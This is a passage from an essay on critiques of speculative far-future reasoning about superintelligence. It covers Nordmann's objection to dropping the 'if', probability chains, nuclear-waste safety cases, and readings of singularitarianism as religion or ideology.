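Accepting or rejecting the strong conclusion matters most when the interests of people alive today conflict with those of the far future. Suppose that postponing superintelligence for a century would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By Bostrom's reasoning the postponement is clearly justified, since a reduction of that size is worth a delay of ten million years. But if superintelligence could cure most diseases, nearly everyone alive today would die before benefiting from it.

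## The objection that speculation turns "if" into "then"

People only have to weigh curing today's diseases against making superintelligence safer if somebody can build a superintelligence. Alfred Nordmann, the philosopher who denied in "Singular Simplicity" that technology as a whole is speeding up, thinks people who debate future technology tend to drop this "if".

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes how the "if" can disappear within a single sentence. A writer begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that we must deal with now, as though the technology were certain to arrive. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional". In one of his examples, if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable in the next 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. In another, if machines come to act more independently, we need to change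 the criminal law so that courts can hold them responsible. We need to do these things only if the technology is coming, and neither sentence gives any reason to think it is.

Nordmann objects that this way of arguing relies on sleight of hand, wastes scarce ethical attention, and raises questions that nobody can now make intelligible.

### An accusation of murder

Nordmann accepts that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing soon is complicit in murder. This turns a question about a possible future into an accusation against people alive now, and into a reason to support the research however unlikely it is to succeed.

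He doesn't quote anyone who goes this far. He cites the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who said only that he saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. But the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made almost exactly this accusation about AI in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that if people stop an AI from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder".

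Nordmann's target was human enhancement and nanotechnology, not the settlement of space, but the same thing can easily happen to Nick Bostrom's estimate of the lives that delay would cost:

- With the "if": if people could settle the Virgo Supercluster, and if each of its stars could support ten billion of them, a century's delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives.
- Without it: every century of delay costs 10²³ lives, so anyone who slows AI down shares the blame.

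The second sentence drops two assumptions about space and adds an unstated one, that faster AI would get us there sooner. Bostrom didn't write that sentence, and he concluded that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed.

### Where the "if" goes missing

Some of Nordmann's examples come from writers who weren't enthusiasts. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist described a world thirty years later in which people live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. The journalist assured readers that this wasn't far-fetched, because it was the most conservative of the scenarios under discussion. Nordmann points out that the journalist made one prediction credible by citing wilder ones, without asking any brain researchers.

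Growth curves can have the same effect. According to notes from a 2006 workshop on connecting brains to computers, paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the notes, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. The notes didn't claim that progress would continue at this rate, but Nordmann thought readers used to Moore's law would assume it would. He also denied that any existing trend led from controlling a device by concentrating to communicating thoughts as fluently as speech.

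In 2023 two American teams used implants to turn attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was too early, but it was closer than readers would have expected from Nordmann's tone. His distinction still holds, because the implants pick up the brain's instructions to the muscles of speech, not thoughts in general. He was right that two points on a curve were poor support for the forecast, but that alone didn't show it was false.

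Enthusiasts can also make a radical change look like the next step in a familiar series. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan described farming, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend our nature. Nordmann replies that these make the world more manageable for people with limited bodies without changing those limits. Kurzweil relies on a similar continuity in his six epochs, where the spread of intelligence through the universe follows DNA, brains and computers.

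### Who has to prove what

In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and Toby Ord argued that much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement may come from status quo bias. As a test, they proposed asking people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Anyone who rejects both changes seems to believe that intelligence is already at its best level, and should be able to say why.

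Nordmann objects that this reverses the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence of the threat, but Bostrom and Ord expect those who won't prepare for an unknowable future to show that they aren't biased. He compares this to the creationist argument that biologists must either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as just another unproven theory.

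This objection seems unfair to the test, which is about whether enhancement would be good, not whether it will happen. One can ask whether a longer life would be better without predicting that anyone will have one.

Nordmann has a better case against something Bostrom wrote elsewhere in 2006. Bostrom said that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on "a big assumption". Nordmann accuses him of treating two outcomes as equally likely just because nobody can rule either out. Bostrom didn't quite say that, and his claim has held up well, since AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. But those researchers had seen 17 more years of progress, while Bostrom's argument in 2006 rested mostly on our ignorance.

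Nordmann contrasts this with climate change, where politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and only then looked for policies and technical measures to slow it. Establishing the trend didn't require them to assume any new abilities or breakthroughs in basic science. He added that no one was calling for ethical reflection on life in a world under water, but that is no longer true. Under a treaty that came into force in 2024, up to 280 citizens of Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, can move to Australia each year. The treaty still follows the order he recommends, because the evidence about sea levels came first.

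By the same standard, the case for preparing for very capable AI was weak in 2007 and is much stronger now, because researchers can measure what AI systems do and how fast they are improving. Nobody has comparable measurements for self-copying probes.

### Is ethical attention scarce?

In *If and Then*, Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource that we shouldn't squander on incredible futures. He developed the point with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology policy, in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), which answers ethicists who had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip say this argument overlooks what else those ethicists could have been doing. While many of them discussed implants that could read thoughts, few examined deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their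 moods and even their personalities.

Nordmann and Rip also think ethicists lend credibility to whatever they discuss, even when they disapprove of it. They observe that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it.

In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the scarcity argument as it applies to AI, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks from AI made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Public concern therefore doesn't seem to be limited to a fixed amount. The study didn't cover research time or grants, where the argument is more plausible, since a philosopher who spends a year on galactic settlement can't spend that year on deep-brain stimulation.

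### Judging a future unlike our own

Nordmann also argues that we can't imagine ourselves as something other than we are. He suggests that a person can wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould because everyone knows what learning the piano involves. But he sees no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. He thinks people who debate enhancement avoid this difficulty by treating strength and intelligence as settings on a machine that can be turned up separately, without asking what the whole person would be like.

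He argues that anyone who tries to judge a transformed future has only bad options. They can appeal to a fixed human nature, which is historically implausible. They can use today's values, though the premise is that these will no longer apply. Otherwise they must either tell future people what is good for them or give up judging.

The difficulty is much greater for minds that exceed ours by as much as ours exceed a mouse's. Nobody knows what would make such a mind's life go well, so we can't infer much from Bostrom's total of 10⁵⁸ lives about how good that future would be. But we don't have to imagine being a superintelligence to know that it would be bad if one killed everyone. Parents also make decisions for children whose adult values they can't foresee, and they mostly manage by keeping the children safe and leaving them choices. The charge is therefore much stronger against detailed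 visions of a good far future than against attempts to avoid a catastrophe.

Nordmann accepts that philosophers can use strange examples. Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything he perceived, and readers can learn from the idea without believing in the demon. Nordmann also thinks ethicists should examine any vision that justifies research somebody is funding now, whether or not the technology will ever work. Some far-future visions now meet this condition. SpaceX told potential investors that it foresees a civilisation able to use the power of a star, and it is reasonable to ask how that vision affects its share price.

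### Preparing for unlikely disasters

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that speculation was a "red herring". She argued that ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, which may be neither current nor likely. Some outcomes are so bad that they are worth preparing for even if they are very improbable. She also warned that restricting debate to realistic scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

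One of her examples was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator then under construction at CERN. People had gone to court to stop it because of an extremely small chance that it would destroy the Earth. Their case relied on expected-value reasoning, so it had the problem of tiny probabilities attached to enormous stakes.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), quotes her example and calls such reasoning a "mere possibility argument". The argument is that A can lead to B, B would be terrible, and so we shouldn't do A. Sometimes this is enough. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, it is reasonable to stop him because the pistol might be loaded.

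But people can invent arguments of this kind without limit. Any new medicine might have an unsuspected lethal side effect, and almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in war. We hear only about the possibilities that somebody has chosen to promote. Hansson therefore asks whether an equally good argument points the other way, and whether there is any scientific reason to single out this possibility. The collider passed this scrutiny, largely because particles from space have always struck the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider's. In 1969 some people feared "polywater", a supposed form of water that would convert all other water into itself. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it didn't exist.

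Fears can persist after the reasons for them are gone. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them the next year, after agreeing on safeguards. Hansson complains that doubts researchers settled decades ago still have a "ghost life" in the ethical literature.

Many possibilities about the far future come in opposed pairs. A superintelligence might destroy humanity, but without one we might have no defence against some other danger. We can't use either possibility to decide what to do until somebody estimates how likely it is. The danger from AI does better on Hansson's second question than polywater did, because researchers have proposed specific ways it could arise and can look for signs of them in existing systems. Roache is right that low probability alone is no reason to ignore a disaster, but Hansson's questions are a good way to decide which improbable disasters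 deserve thought.

### Exploring early without giving advice

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, has defended speculation since 2010 on narrower grounds. He accepts that speculative ideas have a place in thinking about future technology, as long as someone clarifies what kind of knowledge they rest on and nobody calls the result applied ethics. Explorative philosophy, as he calls it, can show what a vision assumes about knowledge or human nature, but regulators can't use it to decide what to do. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School makes this a matter of degree, arguing that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical the work should stay.

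*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to explain why speculative work is worth doing early. Such work can bring out values that people might otherwise ignore, suggest new ways of framing an issue, and raise questions nobody would have asked. AI safety seems a fair example. When Eliezer Yudkowsky began to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent, no machine came close to posing the problem, but the question had already been raised by the time researchers had systems on which to test parts of it.

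In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. One strategy Nordmann describes is to wait until a specific problem appears, as ethicists did with the toxicity of nanoparticles. This works when harm appears gradually and people can correct it, but it would work badly for extinction or lock-in, because nobody would get a second attempt.

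### How heavy the burden is

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggests that people who find his claims about this century "too wild" usually have some simple comparison in mind. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from all the startups that won't be.

A civilisation that lasts billions of years will have tens of millions of centuries. The chance that ours is the most important, by simple counting, is less than one in ten million. Karnofsky raises this to about one in a thousand by arguing that people will probably launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next thousand centuries. That is still more than a hundred times lower than his estimate of 15 to 30 per cent, and he accepts that evidence about AI has to justify the difference.

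The step to one in a thousand itself drops an "if", because it assumes that a galaxy-wide civilisation is coming and that only the timing is uncertain. If there is just a one in ten chance that anyone will launch one in that time, the figure falls to one in 10,000. Karnofsky also offers a version that keeps the "if". It assumes a 10 per cent chance within the next hundred centuries, which again gives one in a thousand. But he offers little support for the 10 per cent beyond how far civilisation has come in 10,000 years.

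Karnofsky has a stronger case on AI itself. A report for Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2100 using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Its best guess was 20 per cent. Karnofsky put the chance of AI that could transform the world at about two in three, so he needed far less specific evidence to justify the difference.

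The burden of proof is therefore fairly light for claims about human-level machines and heavy for claims about a civilisation that lasts billions of years. It also depends on what a speaker wants from the audience, since justifying a seminar takes less evidence than justifying spending a billion dollars.

Karnofsky warns against any rule of reasoning that would make people in the most important century conclude that they weren't living in it. That is a fair warning, but a rule that made them conclude that they were might also convince people in every other century that theirs was the most important.

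### Multiplying the links

The singularitarian chain runs from human-level machines through an intelligence explosion, technological maturity and the settlement of space to persistence. Each "then" becomes the next "if", so a writer who drops a small doubt at every step ends up far too confident. If each link has the same chance, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole chain is:

at 90 per cent each: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

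at 50 per cent each: 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

Karnofsky gives a probability for each step of his argument, so a reader who disagrees can see which figure to dispute. He puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three. If it arrives, he sees at least an even chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that whatever replaces them could create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplied together, these give about one in six (2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2).

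Multiplying can also mislead. Suppose someone thinks we may live in an easy world, where each link has a 90 per cent chance, or in a stubborn one, where each has a 10 per cent chance, and considers the two equally likely. Asked about any single link, they should say 50 per cent. But the chance of the whole chain isn't 3 per cent:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

The answer is nearly ten times higher because the links succeed or fail together. If engineers find that machines can easily improve themselves, for example, they may also find it easier to reach technological maturity.

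The election forecaster Nate Silver made a similar mistake in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Almost any outcome looks unlikely when it is divided into enough stages with even odds. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that a 2 per cent forecast was wrong, but a candidate who got through the early stages had shown much of the strength he needed for the later ones.

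There may also be other routes to the same outcome. Bernal's settlers reached the stars without thinking machines. At 50 per cent a link, the first four links give a 6 per cent chance of settling space. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that people would get there more slowly when the chain fails, the total is 25 per cent:

0.5⁴ + (1 − 0.5⁴) × 0.2 = 0.25

Multiplication is therefore a good check on one particular story, but not on whether humanity has a large future by any route.

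### Nuclear waste and the next million years

Nordmann's complaint doesn't apply to all planning for very distant times. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency set limits for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A person living nearby could receive at most 0.15 millisieverts of radiation a year from it for the first 10,000 years, and 1 millisievert a year after that, up to a million years from now. Nobody has built the repository, but the fuel it was meant to hold already exists, so the plan addresses an actual problem rather than a hypothetical one.

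In October 2026 Finland's government licensed the waste company Posiva to operate Onkalo, a repository for used nuclear fuel on the island of Olkiluoto. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) describes this as the first operating licence for such a repository anywhere. Onkalo has room for 6,500 tonnes of uranium from the country's five reactors, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026).

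To get a licence, a company must present a safety case, an argument that the repository will protect people long after everyone has stopped looking after it. Engineers begin with what the fuel contains and how fast each substance decays. Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 decays in about 24,000 years, so roughly 6 per cent remains after 100,000 years and less than a trillionth after a million.

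Engineers then describe every barrier between the fuel and the surface. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* lists the barriers at Onkalo as a sealed canister of iron and copper, a surrounding layer of bentonite clay, more swelling clay to fill the tunnels, the tunnel seals, and the rock. Engineers work out what could damage each barrier, such as corrosion, an earthquake or the weight of a future ice sheet. For example, a copper shell five centimetres thick would last 100,000 years only if it corroded by less than 0.0005 millimetres a year on average.

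They combine these processes into scenarios, such as one where everything goes as expected, one where a canister leaks early and one where an earthquake breaks several. For each scenario, they calculate how much radioactive material would reach the surface and compare the result with the legal limits. They also vary the uncertain figures to see which matter most.

Outsiders then check the work. At Onkalo, this has taken STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, and outside specialists over 250 person-years since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). World Nuclear News reports in *Regulator in final stages of Finnish repository licence review* that deficiencies and inconsistencies in Posiva's material delayed the review. STUK backed the licence only in August 2026.

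Later that month Posiva drilled the first hole for a canister of spent fuel, 8.4 metres deep. Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026) puts the age of the rock at 1.9 billion years. ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reports that the company still has to finish its tests and inspections before it can bury any fuel, and that it has given no opening date. Posiva says the system will contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years.

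Nobody alive can check that claim directly, but scientists can test many of the premises behind it. From 2007, for instance, some Swedish researchers argued that copper corrodes even in water without oxygen, which would shorten the life of canisters like these. Others strongly disagreed, but laboratories could investigate the question. A Swedish court asked for more evidence about the canisters in 2018, and the government approved Sweden's own repository in 2022.

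The people who assess nuclear waste repositories can't predict human behaviour either, and they mostly don't try. Under the American licensing rules for Yucca Mountain, the applicant was not to project changes in society, human biology, knowledge or technology, and had to assume that people near the site would live much as people there do now. Singularitarian claims about the far future depend on predicting those changes.

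| | Nuclear waste repository | Settled galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exist first | Spent fuel, which is already in storage | Self-copying probes, which nobody has built |
| What the outcome depends on | Decay, corrosion, groundwater and rock | Untried engineering and the choices of unknown minds |
| How the stakes change over time | They shrink as the fuel decays | They grow as settlement spreads |
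| Who checks the premises | A regulator that can refuse to back a licence | Other writers, if they are interested |

Nordmann's objection is therefore mainly to unsupported premises. Longer forecasts make the problem worse because they usually need more premises, and premises about people are the hardest to support.

### Rules that both sides could accept

Critics and defenders of speculation disagree about how much effort the far future deserves, but they could probably agree on these rules:

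1. Keep the "if" with the number. Anyone who repeats the figure of 10²³ lives should also repeat the assumptions about stars and settlers that produced it.
2. Estimate each link on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and mention any other route to the same outcome.
3. Before acting on a mere possibility, look for the opposite one and compare the evidence for each.
4. Keep heavily speculative work theoretical. Someone who wants to spend money or forbid research needs evidence that the technology is coming or, if waiting would make the harm irreversible, at least a plausible account of how the harm could happen.
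5. Ask people with no stake in a promise to check it. Richard Jones reports in *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann wanted a committee of historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth. Nordmann also supported a call for a scientific academy to examine Drexler's nanotechnology. A panel of the US National Research Council did examine it in 2006, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such machines would perform.
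6. Decide in stages. Posiva makes claims about the next 100,000 years, but it applied for a licence only until 2070, and STUK wants it to reassess the repository's safety within ten years.

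## Readings of the singularity as religion and as ideology

Nordmann criticised the way people argue about future technology. Other critics ask why singularitarian ideas appeal to people, where the ideas came from and who pays to spread them. These critics study books, the history of movements and records of donations, so their evidence is more about singularitarians than about machines or galaxies.

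### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular science books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Robert Geraci is a scholar of religion, and Moravec and Kurzweil are his main examples. He matched three features:

| Apocalyptic writing | Books on robotics and AI |
|---|---|
| Believers feel alienated from the present world | Authors are frustrated by bodies that age and brains that think slowly |
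| They long for a new, heavenly world | They look forward to a world of intelligent machines and virtual life |
| They will receive purified bodies to live in it | People will leave their bodies and live on as software |

In 2010 he expanded the article into a book, for which he spent time at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and studied users of the virtual world Second Life. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies his reading to the people who promote AI today.

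Moravec and Kurzweil closely resemble apocalyptic writers, but the resemblance is weaker for other singularitarians. Apocalyptic writers were sure that God would win and reward the faithful. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people stop building it, so believers have no such assurance.

Resemblance also doesn't show that one set of ideas came from the other. The first two features fit almost any campaign for change. People who want to eradicate malaria are unhappy with the world as it is and look forward to a better one. The new body is more distinctive, and at least one borrowing is direct. Frank Tipler, who hoped to steer a collapsing universe, took the name "Omega Point" from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who used it for the final union of the universe with God.

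Part of the religious reading is testable. If a wish to escape death produces the forecasts, people should tend to predict that the singularity will come just within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil, born in 1948, predicts it for 2045, when he would be 97. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern in their collection of AI predictions and didn't find it. The wish therefore doesn't seem to explain the dates, though it may still explain why some people became interested in the singularity.

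In a later book comparing India with the United States, Geraci traces the hope of salvation through technology to Christian theology. ThePrint published an extract as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*. Geraci's argument suggests another test, because if he is right, the hope should have less appeal in places where Christianity had less influence.

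### From a harmless cult to a frightening one

The science journalist John Horgan was, in his own words, the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil there in front of hundreds of "true believers". Kurzweil showed charts of accelerating technology, and Horgan replied that researchers had made little headway against cancer or schizophrenia and didn't know how brains produce minds. He also told the audience about an unpleasant drug trip in which he became a god-like cosmic computer.

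At the time he thought singularitarians were harmless people who were too clever to worship God and so worshipped technology. By 2025 they scared him. ChatGPT had surprised him, and some of the world's richest men had adopted versions of the singularity idea while allying themselves with Donald Trump. Trump's administration was promoting AI investment and cutting regulation.

Horgan changed his mind about how much AI could affect society and how powerful its promoters were. Neither change has much to do with religion, and he still thinks the forecasts are wrong. He overstates part of his evidence. He says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, but doctors have since begun using drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, and some patients with advanced melanoma now survive for many years.

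His account is good evidence of the mood at one meeting but weaker evidence of a cult, since the organisers invited him to tell the audience it was wrong.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, proposed that singularitarianism shares a lineage with six other movements. Their acronym for the group, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is close to Extropianism. Rationalism is a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better, and effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can.

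In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence come from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary that shares the paper's title, explains that they read what leading figures had written, investigative reports on money and contacts between organisations, and histories of eugenics. They concluded that the seven movements share four things:

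1. A common ancestry in eugenics, and many of the same members.
2. A belief that the future holds either utopia or apocalypse.
3. Discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ.
4. Great influence, especially in the technology industry.

The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading British eugenicist. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropian mailing list an email that used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. He repudiated the email when he apologised in 2023, though Grba (2025) complains in *Insidious Imaginaries* that he didn't withdraw the claim about intelligence.

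It is much harder to show what these ideologies have caused than to trace their ancestry. Gebru and Torres say they drive the race to build AGI, though they accept that not everyone who works on it holds them. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits but calls this "only part of the picture". To show that ideology also matters, one would need reason to think the companies would have acted differently without it.

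Ideas from singularitarianism, longtermism and effective altruism probably helped some of the leading AI companies to start when they did. Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through the Singularity Summit of 2010. *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (Kessler, 2024) notes that much of Anthropic's first funding came from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, all of whom supported longtermist causes. The ideas are a weaker explanation of why so many other companies joined in. The Dartmouth organisers hoped for thinking machines in 1956, before most of these movements existed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has made AGI its goal without any obvious debt to effective altruism.

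The philosopher Seth Lazar, who doesn't belong to any of the seven movements, called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging. The term remains in use. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, associates certain people with AI safety and uses the term to argue that their idea of humanity leaves out Black people.

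### Shared premises and opposite aims

People in the bundle disagree about almost everything they want done. Marc Andreessen wants to develop AI as fast as possible, while Yudkowsky wants to halt research on it indefinitely. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* quotes the AI pioneer Richard Sutton as saying that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Max Tegmark, a physicist who wrote about life spreading through the cosmos in *Life 3.0* (2017), leads the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

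Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, uses the dispute between Andreessen and Yudkowsky to argue that Torres treats a debate as a shared creed. Brennan nevertheless concedes that both men assume human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

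Fisher and Severini, who aren't defending any of these movements, similarly find that believers in AGI disagree about when and how it will come and whether it will be a blessing, but share assumptions about technology and history that go back to the singularitarians. The bundle is therefore useful for describing these shared assumptions, but not for predicting what any of these people will ask a government to do.

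Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes the stronger claim that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and emphasise safety and fairness. That same year, Yudkowsky's institute told donors that spending money on the singularity was the most effective way to do good with it. She also points out that the movement talked about safety while supporting the development of the same technologies.

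These documents show that some transhumanists thought carefully about their public image, but the later concern for safety may reflect a real change of mind rather than a disguise. Effective altruism also has roots in the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor.

### Technological salvation

The astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker disputes the science as well as the motives. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes an ideology of technological salvation, whose followers expect technology to solve every problem, remove every limit and defeat death. He argues, for example, that Mars would be a hopeless refuge because Earth would be easier to live on even just after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

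Horgan describes a clip that Becker shows in his talks, in which Jeff Bezos says that people who stay on Earth will eventually have to cap their population and energy use, and that moving into space would fix this. Karnofsky's reasoning about endless growth implies that moving into space would only postpone the cap. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's output in about 1,500 years. Even if every other star in the galaxy shone as brightly as the Sun, taking them over would allow only about 1,300 more years of growth, far too little time to reach most of them.

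Becker makes a good argument against a refuge on Mars this century, but it does not count against everything that a mature civilisation might build in a million years. Horgan's summary treats superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space as parts of one belief, but each needs its own refutation, as do the five links of the singularitarian chain.

### Distant time and present injustice

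In *Deep Time and Microtime* (2024), the media scholar Jakko Kemper argues that the technology industry depends on two kinds of time that nobody can perceive: the microseconds in which computers act and the billions of years in which the Earth's minerals formed. He begins with the Clock of the Long Now, which is meant to keep time for millennia. Jeff Bezos gave $42 million towards the clock, which will stand on his land in Texas, and Kemper contrasts it with Amazon's same-day delivery.

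One of Kemper's examples is a fibre-optic cable from Chicago to New York. Engineers drilled through the ancient Allegheny Mountains to lay it so that financial traders could save 1.3 milliseconds. Kemper thinks this kind of computing uses up the deep past and, through mining and pollution, limits the future. He also argues that technology billionaires fund longtermism in an "attempt to control" how people think about time. If nearly all value lies in the far future, injustice today looks small, and halting technological development looks like a crime against posterity.

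Some longtermist writing supports him. Kessler quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2013 that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country seemed substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. Toby Ord ranks climate change well below AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

Kemper's inference about motive is the weakest part of his argument. He names Musk, Bezos, Thiel and Bankman-Fried as funders, but their funding doesn't show what they hoped to achieve. The foundation behind the clock dates from 1996, about twenty years before philosophers began to use the word "longtermism". The traders didn't need a theory of the far future to justify their cable, since it made them money.

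Kemper praises environmental scholars who use deep time to encourage restraint, so he doesn't object to thinking about it as such. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of AI executives, likewise finds that people use longtermism both to warn against AI and to present AGI as necessary for humanity's future.

### Speculation in the AI industry

Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, surveys AI speculation from science fiction to company announcements. He argues that "intelligence" has no precise definition, so promoters can claim almost anything about machines that have more of it. He says one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" in many of their stories without changing the meaning.

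He also describes how speculation could help large companies. Their leaders warn that AGI might be catastrophic and that not every company can be trusted with it, and suggest licensing only those with strong internal controls. A licence would protect these companies from competitors, but outsiders still couldn't check their work, much of which they keep secret.

This is a plausible account of an incentive, but Grba mostly collects other critics' arguments, and he misdescribes Bostrom, one of his main targets. He objects that software has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argues that a machine might seek power as a means to some other purpose. Grba also says that Bostrom doesn't explain how superintelligence would emerge, instead of disputing the possible routes that Bostrom describes in a chapter of *Superintelligence*.

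### What the origin of a belief can show

According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some AI ethicists think these ideological origins undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of AI safety work. But a bad origin doesn't make a claim false. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, which Gebru and Torres's field routinely uses.

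Still, the origins of a belief matter. A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is no evidence of the room's temperature, even when the room is at 20 degrees. Similarly, if people would believe in a singularity whether or not one was coming, their belief is no evidence either way.

The effect can also be partial. Suppose that 60 per cent of enthusiasts would expect a singularity by 2045 if one were really coming, and 50 per cent would expect it even if it weren't. Learning that an enthusiast expects it should then multiply the odds by only 60/50, or 1.2. Someone who had put the chance at 20 per cent (odds of 0.25) should raise it to about 23 per cent (odds of 0.3). The starting estimate of 20 per cent isn't affected, because it rests on other evidence.

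The history of a belief matters most when there is little other evidence by which to judge it. It weakens Kurzweil's claim that the universe will "wake up", which depends largely on his own sense of what intelligence is for, but not measurements of the Sun's output or estimates of the returns to AI research. Critics' beliefs can be examined in the same way. Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the great discoveries were over, so he too had a reason to find the singularity implausible.

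### Whether the forecasts serve power

The charge that far-future forecasts are false and the charge that they help powerful people are independent, but critics often conflate them. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The gap didn't exist, but the warning helped to justify military spending. In the 1980s scientists warned correctly that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and DuPont, a chemical company developing substitutes, stood to gain from a ban.

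Becker thinks predictions of disaster also serve the powerful. Religion News Service quotes him as saying that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve our problems. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability" and governments an excuse not to act. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that companies and investors use an uncertain future to justify sacrifices now. Assessing these claims requires examining money, lobbying and political agendas rather than growth curves.

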